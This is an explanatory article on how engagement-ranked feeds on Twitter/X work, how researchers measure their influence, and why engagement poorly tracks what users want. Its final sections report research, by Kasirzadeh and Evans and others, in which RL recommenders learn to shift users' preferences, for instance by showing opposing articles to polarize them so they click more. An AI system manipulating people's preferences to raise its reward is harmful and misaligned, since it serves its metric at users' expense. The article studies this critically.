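# What Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems Show About Machine Influence on Individuals

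## How a recommender system chooses what each person sees, and how its influence is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs) for each user, usually by predicting that user's behaviour. YouTube, TikTok, Spotify, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) all use them. On a social network, the system produces an algorithmic feed, which is ordered by predicted engagement and often includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

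Companies have been fitting recommender systems to individual people for more than a decade, and no larger record exists of machines optimizing against individual data. Researchers have long studied whether the systems have changed those people or mostly served them what they already liked, and the literature is rather messy. Understanding it takes some knowledge of how the systems work and how researchers measure influence.

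### From hundreds of millions of posts to one feed

Twitter is a convenient example because it published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who examined the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that Twitter used the same engagement-prediction design as most large platforms.

Twitter's recommender first gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets from a pool of hundreds of millions, using methods that needed relatively little computation. By the company's own account, users were posting roughly 500 million tweets a day, and running a large model over all of them whenever somebody opened the app would have taken far too much computation. Twitter wrote that, on average, half of the feed came from accounts the user followed. A model called Real Graph estimated how likely a user and an author were to interact, and the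 higher the estimate, the more of that author's tweets became candidates.

Finding good posts from strangers is harder. Twitter looked at what the people you follow, and people similar to you, had engaged with. It also used embeddings, lists of numbers that place users and posts in a shared space where closeness stands in for similar interests. One such space consisted of 145,000 communities, ranging from groups of friends to hundreds of millions of people interested in news or pop culture. These methods all relied on users' own behavior. Twitter's *RETREIVAL SIGNALS* (original spelling), a technical document on GitHub, lists follows, unfollows, mutes, blocks, likes, withdrawn likes and reposts among the inputs.

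A neural network with about 48 million parameters then took in thousands of features and estimated the probability that the user would engage with each candidate post in each of ten ways, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The software combined the ten probabilities into one score and sorted the posts by it. Filters and rules of thumb then adjusted the list, partly for variety, and the software added ads last. The whole sequence ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

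The servers then log the user's reactions. X's repository overview describes a real-time stream of user actions and a service that collects both explicit signals, such as likes, and implicit ones, such as profile visits and clicks. Twitter trained its ranking network continuously on interactions with posts, so new reactions affected later predictions. Narayanan considers this data much more important than the code. He argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

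The log holds a user's reactions only to posts that the system selected, so researchers don't know how the user would have reacted to the rest.

### The score

The step that combines the probabilities is simple enough to write down. For a user $u$ and an item $i$,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid u, i)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions (like, reply, repost and so on), $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on seeing this item, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. The model estimates the probabilities from data. People at the company choose the weights, and that is where a judgement enters about how much a reply is worth compared with a like. The sum covers the predicted response to one post at one moment; a system that learns over longer horizons has different incentives.

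Twitter adjusts its weights often and stores them separately from the code, so it had to publish them in their own file. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Social Media Today listed the 2023 values. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same figures for likes, reposts and replies, and adds that this set had already replaced an earlier one. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 reading of X's newer code by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider.

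| Action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 | about 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | about 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Follow | – | about 4 |
| Share by copying the post's link | – | about 20 |

A dash means the published summary has no figure for that action. The two columns are for different models, so it is safer to compare weights within a year than across years.

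Take two posts competing for the same slot, and ignore every action except likes and replies. The model gives the first post a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.002 chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights it scores

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 13.5 \times 0.002 = 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077.$$

The second post has a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply:

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 13.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28.$$

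The second post scores much higher, even though this user is five times less likely to like it. With the 2026 weights, the first post scores 0.06 and the second 0.11, so the second still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. The first post ranks higher only if the weight on a reply drops below about 2.2. The predictions are the same in every version of the example, so changing a number in a settings file is enough to change which post ranks first.

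A post's reach cannot be calculated from its score alone. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor between two and four. Narayanan points out that the resulting gain in audience could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold, because a higher score only moves a post up the list, and what happens after that depends on the competing posts and on how users respond. Twitter could measure the gain by experiment, but outsiders who had only the code could not.

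### What X has disclosed since 2023

Musk, who owns the company, promised on 10 January 2026 to open-source a new version of the algorithm within seven days and to do so again every four weeks. X published the code on 20 January, and PPC Land (2026) described it as the complete source code for the For You feed, the default feed on X. In August, X published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than its previous release, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, so the January code must have been incomplete. The August version included the filters and the parameters that weigh the different signals, and X let outside specialists in recommender systems review it before publication.

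X also began to test a page where users can look up labels that may limit the visibility of their account or posts. The company says it wants people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The pilot covers randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. X kept private the systems that use Grok, its sister company's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it says spammers would exploit them.

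This is far more than most platforms publish, but it leaves out most of what someone studying influence needs. In 2023, Narayanan named three ingredients: the configuration (which signals go in and how the company defines engagement), the trained models, and the feedback loop between users and the algorithm. X has now published much of the configuration. The trained models reflect private behaviour, which is why Twitter withheld them in 2023. The feedback loop isn't in any file, so researchers can only learn about it by studying people.

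### What people see, do, believe and want

"Influence" covers at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

A recommender system affects what people see by selecting items for them, though how much its selection differs from what they would have found anyway is still worth measuring. It may also affect what they do, such as how long they stay, what they click, whom they follow, and perhaps whether they buy something or attend a protest. It may affect what they believe about the world or about other people. Finally, what it shows them may change what they want or like, an effect called preference shaping.

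Suppose a video service starts showing someone clips about barefoot running. Her feed has changed, and if she watches the clips to the end, so has her behaviour. She may come to believe that barefoot running prevents injuries, or she may find it silly and keep watching because the clips are short and come up next. If a year later she looks for such clips on a service that has never recommended them, or tells an interviewer that she loves the sport, there is some reason to say that what she wants has changed.

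A feed can change what people see, what they do, or what they believe without changing the others. Evidence that a feed is full of partisan posts shows exposure, but not whether anyone who scrolled past them changed their mind. More watch time might mean that people like the videos more, or it might equally mean that autoplay removed the moment at which they used to stop. A survey that finds no shift in political attitudes does not rule out that the feed took up two hours of people's evenings.

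What people want is the hardest to measure. Their behaviour inside the app is a poor guide because the app chose the options. Researchers can ask people what they want (their stated preferences) or observe what they choose when the system no longer selects the options. Both kinds of evidence are rarer than click data.

### Three kinds of study

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers set up automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform recommends to them, without needing the company's cooperation. Because the researchers fully control the accounts, they can make two accounts differ in only one respect, such as a history of conservative rather than progressive videos. Any consistent difference in recommendations then comes from how the platform treats that history. However, an account programmed to click the top recommendation a hundred times in a row follows a path that exists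 in the system but that almost no person may take. Automated accounts also have no beliefs or desires that could change, so an audit can at most provide evidence about exposure, meaning what the platform offers in response to a certain pattern of behaviour.

Usage records come from browsing histories that volunteers share or from the platform's own logs. They show what real people watched and clicked, often for thousands of users over months, including how common a behaviour is. Some also record the page a person came from, so researchers can separate clicks on a recommendation from arrivals through a search or a link. But it is hard to tell from these records whether recommendations caused a behaviour. If a man watches a lot of fringe political videos and the platform recommends a lot of them to him, the recommendations may have created his interest, or he may have had it before he joined.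 Because the system personalizes on past behaviour, the records would look nearly the same in both cases.

Randomized experiments deal with this problem by assigning people to different feeds at random. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the assignment. Researchers can measure any of the four kinds of influence if they ask the right questions or collect the right data. But most people will not accept a strange feed for years, and an experiment of several weeks gives little evidence about slow change. Participants have usually agreed to take part, and they may not resemble those who declined. When an experiment changes the feeds of only some users, the rest of the platform stays the same, and everyone else still writes posts that do well under the old ranking.

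Some participants in these experiments ignore the feed they were assigned or switch back to their old one. Dropping them would bias the comparison, since people who switch back probably differ from people who stay. Researchers therefore report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not participants complied. If 70% of a group stick with a new feed and feel 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while the other 30% ignore it and feel no different, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. Dividing this by the share who complied gives the 2-point effect on those who used the new feed, assuming the assignment did not affect those who ignored it.

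The other term is the standard deviation (SD) effect, which is an effect divided by the spread of the outcome among people. This lets us compare effects measured in different units, such as points on a feeling scale and minutes of use. If answers on that scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 1.4-point effect is 0.07 SD. If the answers also follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. That is a small change for one person, but the same change across a whole country might matter in a close election.

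Detecting small effects reliably takes large studies. A two-group experiment needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD under the conventional 5% significance test, and about 6,300 per group for an effect of 0.05 SD. A null result from 400 people per group is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one. The width of the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) often matters more than whether the result is null.

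### Compared with what?

An experiment measures a difference between groups, so the meaning of its result depends on what the comparison group got. Suppose people score 50 on a measure of political hostility after a month with an algorithmic feed, 50 after a month with a chronological feed, and 47 after a month without the platform. Researchers could correctly report that the algorithm has no effect if they compared the two feeds, or that social media makes people more hostile if they compared people with and without the platform.

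The chronological feed is the most popular comparison, but it is not quite a neutral baseline. On Twitter in 2023, switching to it would have removed the posts from strangers, about half of the feed, and reordered the rest, so either change could explain a difference in outcomes. A chronological feed also favours accounts that post often. People tend to spend less time on it, according to earlier work on user retention reviewed in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so the comparison mixes up what people saw with how much they saw. The recommender also shapes the list of followed accounts, because X's repository includes a service that suggests whom to follow.

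Taking people off the platform altogether measures a much broader effect, which includes losing the ranking, friends, news and notifications, as well as whatever people do with the free hours, which may well be using another app. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to quit, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether the ranking formula is at fault.

A third option keeps the platform and its posts and changes only the order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this with people's own Twitter/X feeds. They used a language model to label the values each post expresses, such as caring or achievement, and re-ranked the posts by the values each participant considered important. Participants then tried to pick out the re-ranked feed from the default engagement feed without being told which was which. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the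 feeds apart, though less well when they combined many values. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average τ between the new order and the engagement order was 0.06, so the two orders were almost unrelated on average. The experiments measured exposure and whether people noticed the change. Measuring an effect on beliefs would have required leaving people with the new order for a while and then asking about their beliefs.

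## Why engagement is a poor guide to what people want

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. If a user watches cooking videos to the end, the system shows her more of them, and usually nobody asks whether she is glad she watched them. Some companies run surveys or offer a "Do not recommend" button, but these give them very little data compared with the clicks and watch time that everyone who opens the app produces.

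What people say they want can differ from what they do, and they often know it. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the posts that draw engagement from the posts they thought an ideal feed should put first. Such a gap could be harmless, as when people say they would like to read more serious books but are happy enough with thrillers. It matters more if optimizing for behaviour makes people worse off in their own judgment.

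### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a simple model of how engagement could be a poor guide to what people want. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone moves it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would probably have been fine.

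The model treats each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, thinks ahead, and decides whether to open the app.

The user sees items one after another. With probability $p$, the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average, and it stays interested after each one with probability $q$, the content's "span". For each item she views, she gives up $W$, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.

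A session then has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and she gains $\bar v - W$ from each. In the second phase, system 2 wants to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and she loses $W$ on each. So the expected session length $T$ and the expected value of the session to system 2, $S$, are

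$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $E[S]$ would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, so the time spent and the value are both zero. Moreishness adds to the time spent but subtracts from the value.

Let $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and increase only the moreishness:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Value to the user |
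|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| anything higher | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the moreishness of content changes, meaning how strongly it tempts a user to keep going, engagement peaks at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. A company that made its content slightly more moreish every month would see sessions get longer until the user quit "cold turkey".

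The company could also have reached 14 items per session by raising the span to about 0.93 and leaving moreishness at zero. The session would then be worth 7 to the user instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it whether its content is moreish. The harm comes from inferring preferences from behaviour. It doesn't depend on the company putting ad revenue first, since Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company is trying to make its users happy. A well-meaning outsider who re-ranked the feed using the same behaviour would have the same problem.

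Some moreishness can be good for the user. Suppose that more moreish content is also better, so that $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. The user is then best off at $p = 0.5$, where she consumes 11 items worth 6 in total, compared with 5 when there is no moreishness. If the company raises $p$ until engagement peaks, at about 0.9, she consumes between 18 and 19 items that are worth nothing to her in total. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to $p = 0.5$.

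The model is theoretical, and the numbers above are only illustrations. Users of a real platform would quit at different points, so it would probably lose them gradually. The model also assumes that system 2 accurately predicts how much a visit will be worth. Someone who always underestimates how long she'll stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off. The model leaves out compulsive use, in which past consumption changes later wants. It also counts only the user's reflective judgment as what she really wants, a philosophical choice that someone who enjoyed the chips might dispute.

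### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

Researchers have to ask users to find out whether a real feed shows them more tempting but unsatisfying content than they would like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about their feeds in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2025).

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-work site and had them install a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, covering the page so that nobody read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets shuffled together. For each tweet, they judged which emotions its author expressed and which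 they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, whether its author was attacking the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

Earlier studies had found that angry tweets get more engagement, but that could simply mean that people follow angry accounts. Comparing the engagement-ranked feed with the newest tweets from followed accounts controls for which accounts people follow. Asking users about each tweet is also useful because someone may follow an account for its jokes but dislike its politics.

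The tweets in the engagement feed expressed much more anger (0.47 SD), especially the political ones (0.75 SD). The political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Reading the tweets made people feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD). The researchers had expected readers to come away happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their feeds for retention and that good moods bring people back. Readers did feel a little happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 labeled the tweets in place of the readers, so it doesn't seem to come from readers being too sensitive.

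The answers about what people wanted to see are more mixed. Overall, participants rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter had already found in internal experiments that the engagement feed makes people spend more time on the platform. Time spent therefore conflicts with stated preference for political tweets, and agrees with it only barely for the feed as a whole. This is decent evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want from political content, but much weaker evidence about other content.

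Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each person's ratings of roughly twenty tweets as 1 (wanted), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (unwanted) and built a new feed from the top ten tweets. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility, and more happiness, than the engagement feed.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people still quite like hearing their opponents criticized, even when they have time to think about it. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

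That fits poorly with the idea that partisanship is a system 1 impulse that system 2 would overrule. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Engagement ranking showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may hold their political loyalties more deliberately.

The trade-off may be milder than it looks. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, people saw much less hostile content without seeing more from their own side. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. A company could draw on far more tweets, including polite ones from the other party.

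The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a national survey, and people don't normally use Twitter by reading twenty tweets for a questionnaire. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's effect, since recommendations influence whom people follow.

### Replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their general values rather than their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a scheme of 19 values that psychologists have tested in many cultures. A browser extension collected each participant's For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from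 accounts they follow.

The researchers used a language model, fine-tuned on human judgements, to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would rise in the For You feed. Posts about security, tradition and obeying rules were more likely to rise, while posts about dependability, caring for others and protecting nature were less likely.

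They compared these results with the questionnaires using Spearman's rank correlation, which can be read like Kendall's τ and is negative when two rankings tend to run in opposite directions.

| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the algorithm amplified (second study) | −0.20 | 0.04 |
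| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that roughly share their values, but X's ranking then tends to favour the posts that reflect those values less. Over the whole sample, the correlation between users' values and the values the ranking amplified was −0.15. This is weak, but the correlation would be positive if the feed matched what people care about. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in the second study it disappeared for Republicans.

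Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the system to show people posts they dislike. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, yet in 2023 X weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like (13.5 to 0.5). Those weights may have changed by late 2024. If they are right about replies, a Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes would lead the system to show her more of them, and she would argue with those as well.

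The researchers say they did not test this loop causally, and their data on it are thin. They had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the bottom row of the table rests on about 65 replies, and the correlations in that row are close to zero. There is also a simpler explanation, because the researchers seem to have estimated one set of amplified values for the whole sample and compared it with each person's own. If so, Democrats could score worse, whether or not they reply to anything, just because X promotes tradition and security to everybody and Democrats care less about those values. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein acknowledged that X may simply have more right-wing content.

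Some coverage went further than the results. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from the university institute that helped fund the work, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table suggests the reverse for likes and reposts, which were the great majority of users' actions.

The day after the paper came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X that its finding was out of date. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. In July, X had therefore given the predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This may be the "small tweak" he had announced on 13 July, which Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people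 you already follow* (2026) reported.

Bier's response is better evidence for the loop than anything in the paper, since he was in a position to know. His claim that X has fixed the problem is harder to assess. He didn't explain how X measures ragebait in the post 404 Media quoted, and Epstein's feeds date from 2024, so they can't be used to test a change made in 2026. Assodigitale's *X amplifica i post che suscitano rabbia* (2026), an Italian report from 20 August, treats the figure as Bier's own and adds that outsiders have no independent data to verify it. Outsiders might be able to find the boost in the code X published in August, but someone would have to collect new feeds and compare them with the old ones to find out how the boost changed what people saw.

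### Ranking by values instead

If behaviour is misleading, a platform could let people say what they value and rank posts by that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked about people's values with a questionnaire in their first experiment. In the second, participants adjusted controls for each value and watched their X feed change in real time. The settings they chose often matched their personal values, so people's answers are at least fairly consistent when researchers ask in different ways. Participants could recognize a re-ranked version of their own feed, and adjusting more values made it harder to recognize only up to a point.

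*Alexandria* (2025) describes a larger set of 78 values that users of X can choose from to re-rank their feed. Participants said it was easier to find values that suited them in the full library than in a single value system. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that *Alexandria* has no way to represent conflicts between values. A feed has limited room, so promoting posts about achievement will push down posts about something else, and Schwartz's scheme specifies which values conflict.

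In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to build feeds, to one of three ranking algorithms for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One of the three imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms. Diversifying people's feeds cut their exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform just as much. So people don't miss at least some of the content that engagement ranking adds.

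Ranking by values could also show people only their own side, as Milli's re-ranked feed partly did. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people do want variety. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* offer some support for his guess, because they thought about their feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives. A yes or no on each post can't capture that. Asking people what mix of posts they want might therefore get a less partisan answer than asking about one post at a time, but none of these studies compared the two.

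### The case for engagement

A defender of engagement can use much of the same evidence. Likes and reposts fit people's stated values rather well in Epstein's data, and Milli's participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement. Users who dislike the algorithmic feed can switch to the chronological one, so those who stay are, in a sense, choosing it. It would be odd for a researcher to tell adults that they don't really like what they look at every day.

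Surveys are also an imperfect guide to what people want. Someone who says she wants more foreign news and then scrolls past it every morning may have weak willpower, or she may have given the answer that sounded better. Some of the young adults in the news study were also thinking about what other people ought to see, not just what they would enjoy themselves. Chatbot developers face a related problem, because users may rate a flattering answer highly.

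The two-selves model supports part of this defence. Its user opens the app only when she expects to gain from it, so her coming back does show that the feed is better than nothing. But in the table above, the user at $p = 0.8$ keeps coming back for a value of 1, when the same platform could have given her 5. She may also stay because her friends are there, which has little to do with the ranking.

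The defence is more convincing for some kinds of engagement than for others. Following, liking and reposting are fairly deliberate, and they matched people's values, but replying didn't. None of these studies compared watch time with values. *The Missing Link*, an article on institutions that could improve online information, acknowledges that algorithms need not be misaligned with all of users' interests. But it reports that only 7% of the content on Instagram and 17% on Facebook now comes from friends or followed accounts, so whom people choose to follow there determines little of what they see.

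## Why a system that maximizes engagement could learn to change its users

X's scoring formula adds up a user's predicted responses to one post at one moment and leaves out what she does later. Companies have good reasons to include later behaviour, since a post that gets an angry reply today may make someone delete the app next week, and a system that learned from later behaviour could avoid showing it. But what a person sees today may also affect what she wants tomorrow. If so, a system that counts tomorrow's clicks can get more of them by changing her, for instance by making her easier to satisfy.

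The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system that maximizes engagement could learn to change its users. Several groups have formalized the argument and tested it on simulated users. Whether it applies to real platforms depends on how people's tastes change and how far ahead the platforms' systems optimize.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

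Researchers usually formalize the problem as a Markov decision process. This is the standard framework for reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At step $t$ the user is in some state $s_t$. The system takes an action $a_t$, which here means showing an item, and receives a reward $r_t$, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The user then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability given by the transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The system looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing the next item, that maximizes the expected total

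$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the system gives to future rewards. If it is 0, only the next click matters, and researchers call the system myopic. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead the system plans.

A user's preferences belong in the state because they affect what she will click, but the system can't observe them and has only its log. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

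A recommendation can affect later rewards in two ways. It can match what the user already likes, or it can change her hidden interests, which then change her later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where a system can gain reward by changing the user's interests. They say that a system exploits user tampering when, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

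In this literature, an "incentive" to do something means only that doing it would raise the score. A system can therefore have an incentive to manipulate users even if the software has no concept of manipulation and the company never considered the possibility.

### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks a balanced item with probability 0.5, no matter how many she has seen. She clicks an extreme item with probability 0.3 at first, but each extreme item she sees raises that probability by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9.

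A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows a balanced item. Since balanced items don't change her, it makes the same choice in every round and gets 5.0 clicks in ten rounds on average. A system that shows her only extreme items gets

$$0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 6.9.$$

It loses 0.3 clicks over the first two rounds, breaks even in the third, and gains 2.2 clicks over the rest. The extreme strategy is only worthwhile if the system looks far enough ahead:

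| Rounds the system counts | Clicks, balanced only | Clicks, extreme only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

We can see where the incentive comes from by writing down the best total $V_n(x)$ that a system can expect with $n$ rounds left, when the user's current chance of clicking an extreme item is $x$:

$$V_n(x) = \max\{\,0.5 + V_{n-1}(x),\;\; x + V_{n-1}(\min(x+0.1,\,0.9))\,\}, \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

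A myopic system compares only 0.5 and $x$. A planner also counts the future value $V_{n-1}$, which is higher for a user who has come to like extreme items. If the interaction has no fixed end and future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$, the extreme strategy has the higher value once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.69.

The planner exploits user tampering as defined above. If the user's chance of clicking an extreme item had stayed at 0.3, the planner would have shown her only balanced items.

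A user who clicked half of what she saw now clicks nine items in ten, so the change looks like a success in the click log. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour would conclude that the system now serves her better. The example doesn't show whether she is worse off, since someone who came to love opera could produce the same click rates.

The example also leaves out users who quit. Suppose each extreme item has a 10% chance of making her leave for good. The extreme strategy then gets about 4.1 clicks in ten rounds, so a planner would show balanced items instead. If the chance is 5%, the extreme strategy gets about 5.3 clicks, which is still slightly better than showing balanced items. A system that plans ahead can therefore protect users or harm them, depending on whether the change makes them leave.

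### What simulated recommenders learned

In the worked example, the transition function is known. A real system would have to learn it from clicks, and Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm could do this. Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user, including a "strong left" user who began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking any other. Drawing on research by Bail and colleagues on exposure to opposing views, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a chance of 0.75.

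They trained the recommender with Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring his leanings, mostly by showing him left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed him mainly right-wing articles, which he rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which he now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they liked, since its recommendations couldn't shift them. It followed the same three phases with kinds of user that were not in its training.

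This can increase total clicks. If the right-wing articles push the strong left user's click probability all the way to 0.75, the last 15 articles get about 11 clicks instead of 6. Showing him the seven right-wing articles loses only about 2 clicks, because he clicks each with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4.

But a crude alternative did about as well. It picked articles at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one would have earned similar rewards. I think it also weakens the commercial version of the argument, since a company in this simulated world would have lost little by choosing the simpler policy. The random phase includes a few polarizing articles by chance, so the comparison doesn't show what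 a policy with no tampering would earn.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different model of how people change. Each simulated user's taste is a point on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect the feed to offer, following an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues. The researchers also made users choose less randomly at two spots on the circle, which makes it easier to get engagement from them there. A long-horizon RL system moved users far from where they started and gathered them in one region. A myopic system moved them the same way, but less.

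### Short-sighted systems with long-sighted selection

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can learn to change its users even if it is kept myopic, so that nothing in its training is meant to reward it for doing so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself caused, and a recommender's inputs are its users.

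One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore defect every time, and ordinary learners almost always did. The test looks for cooperation because a learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

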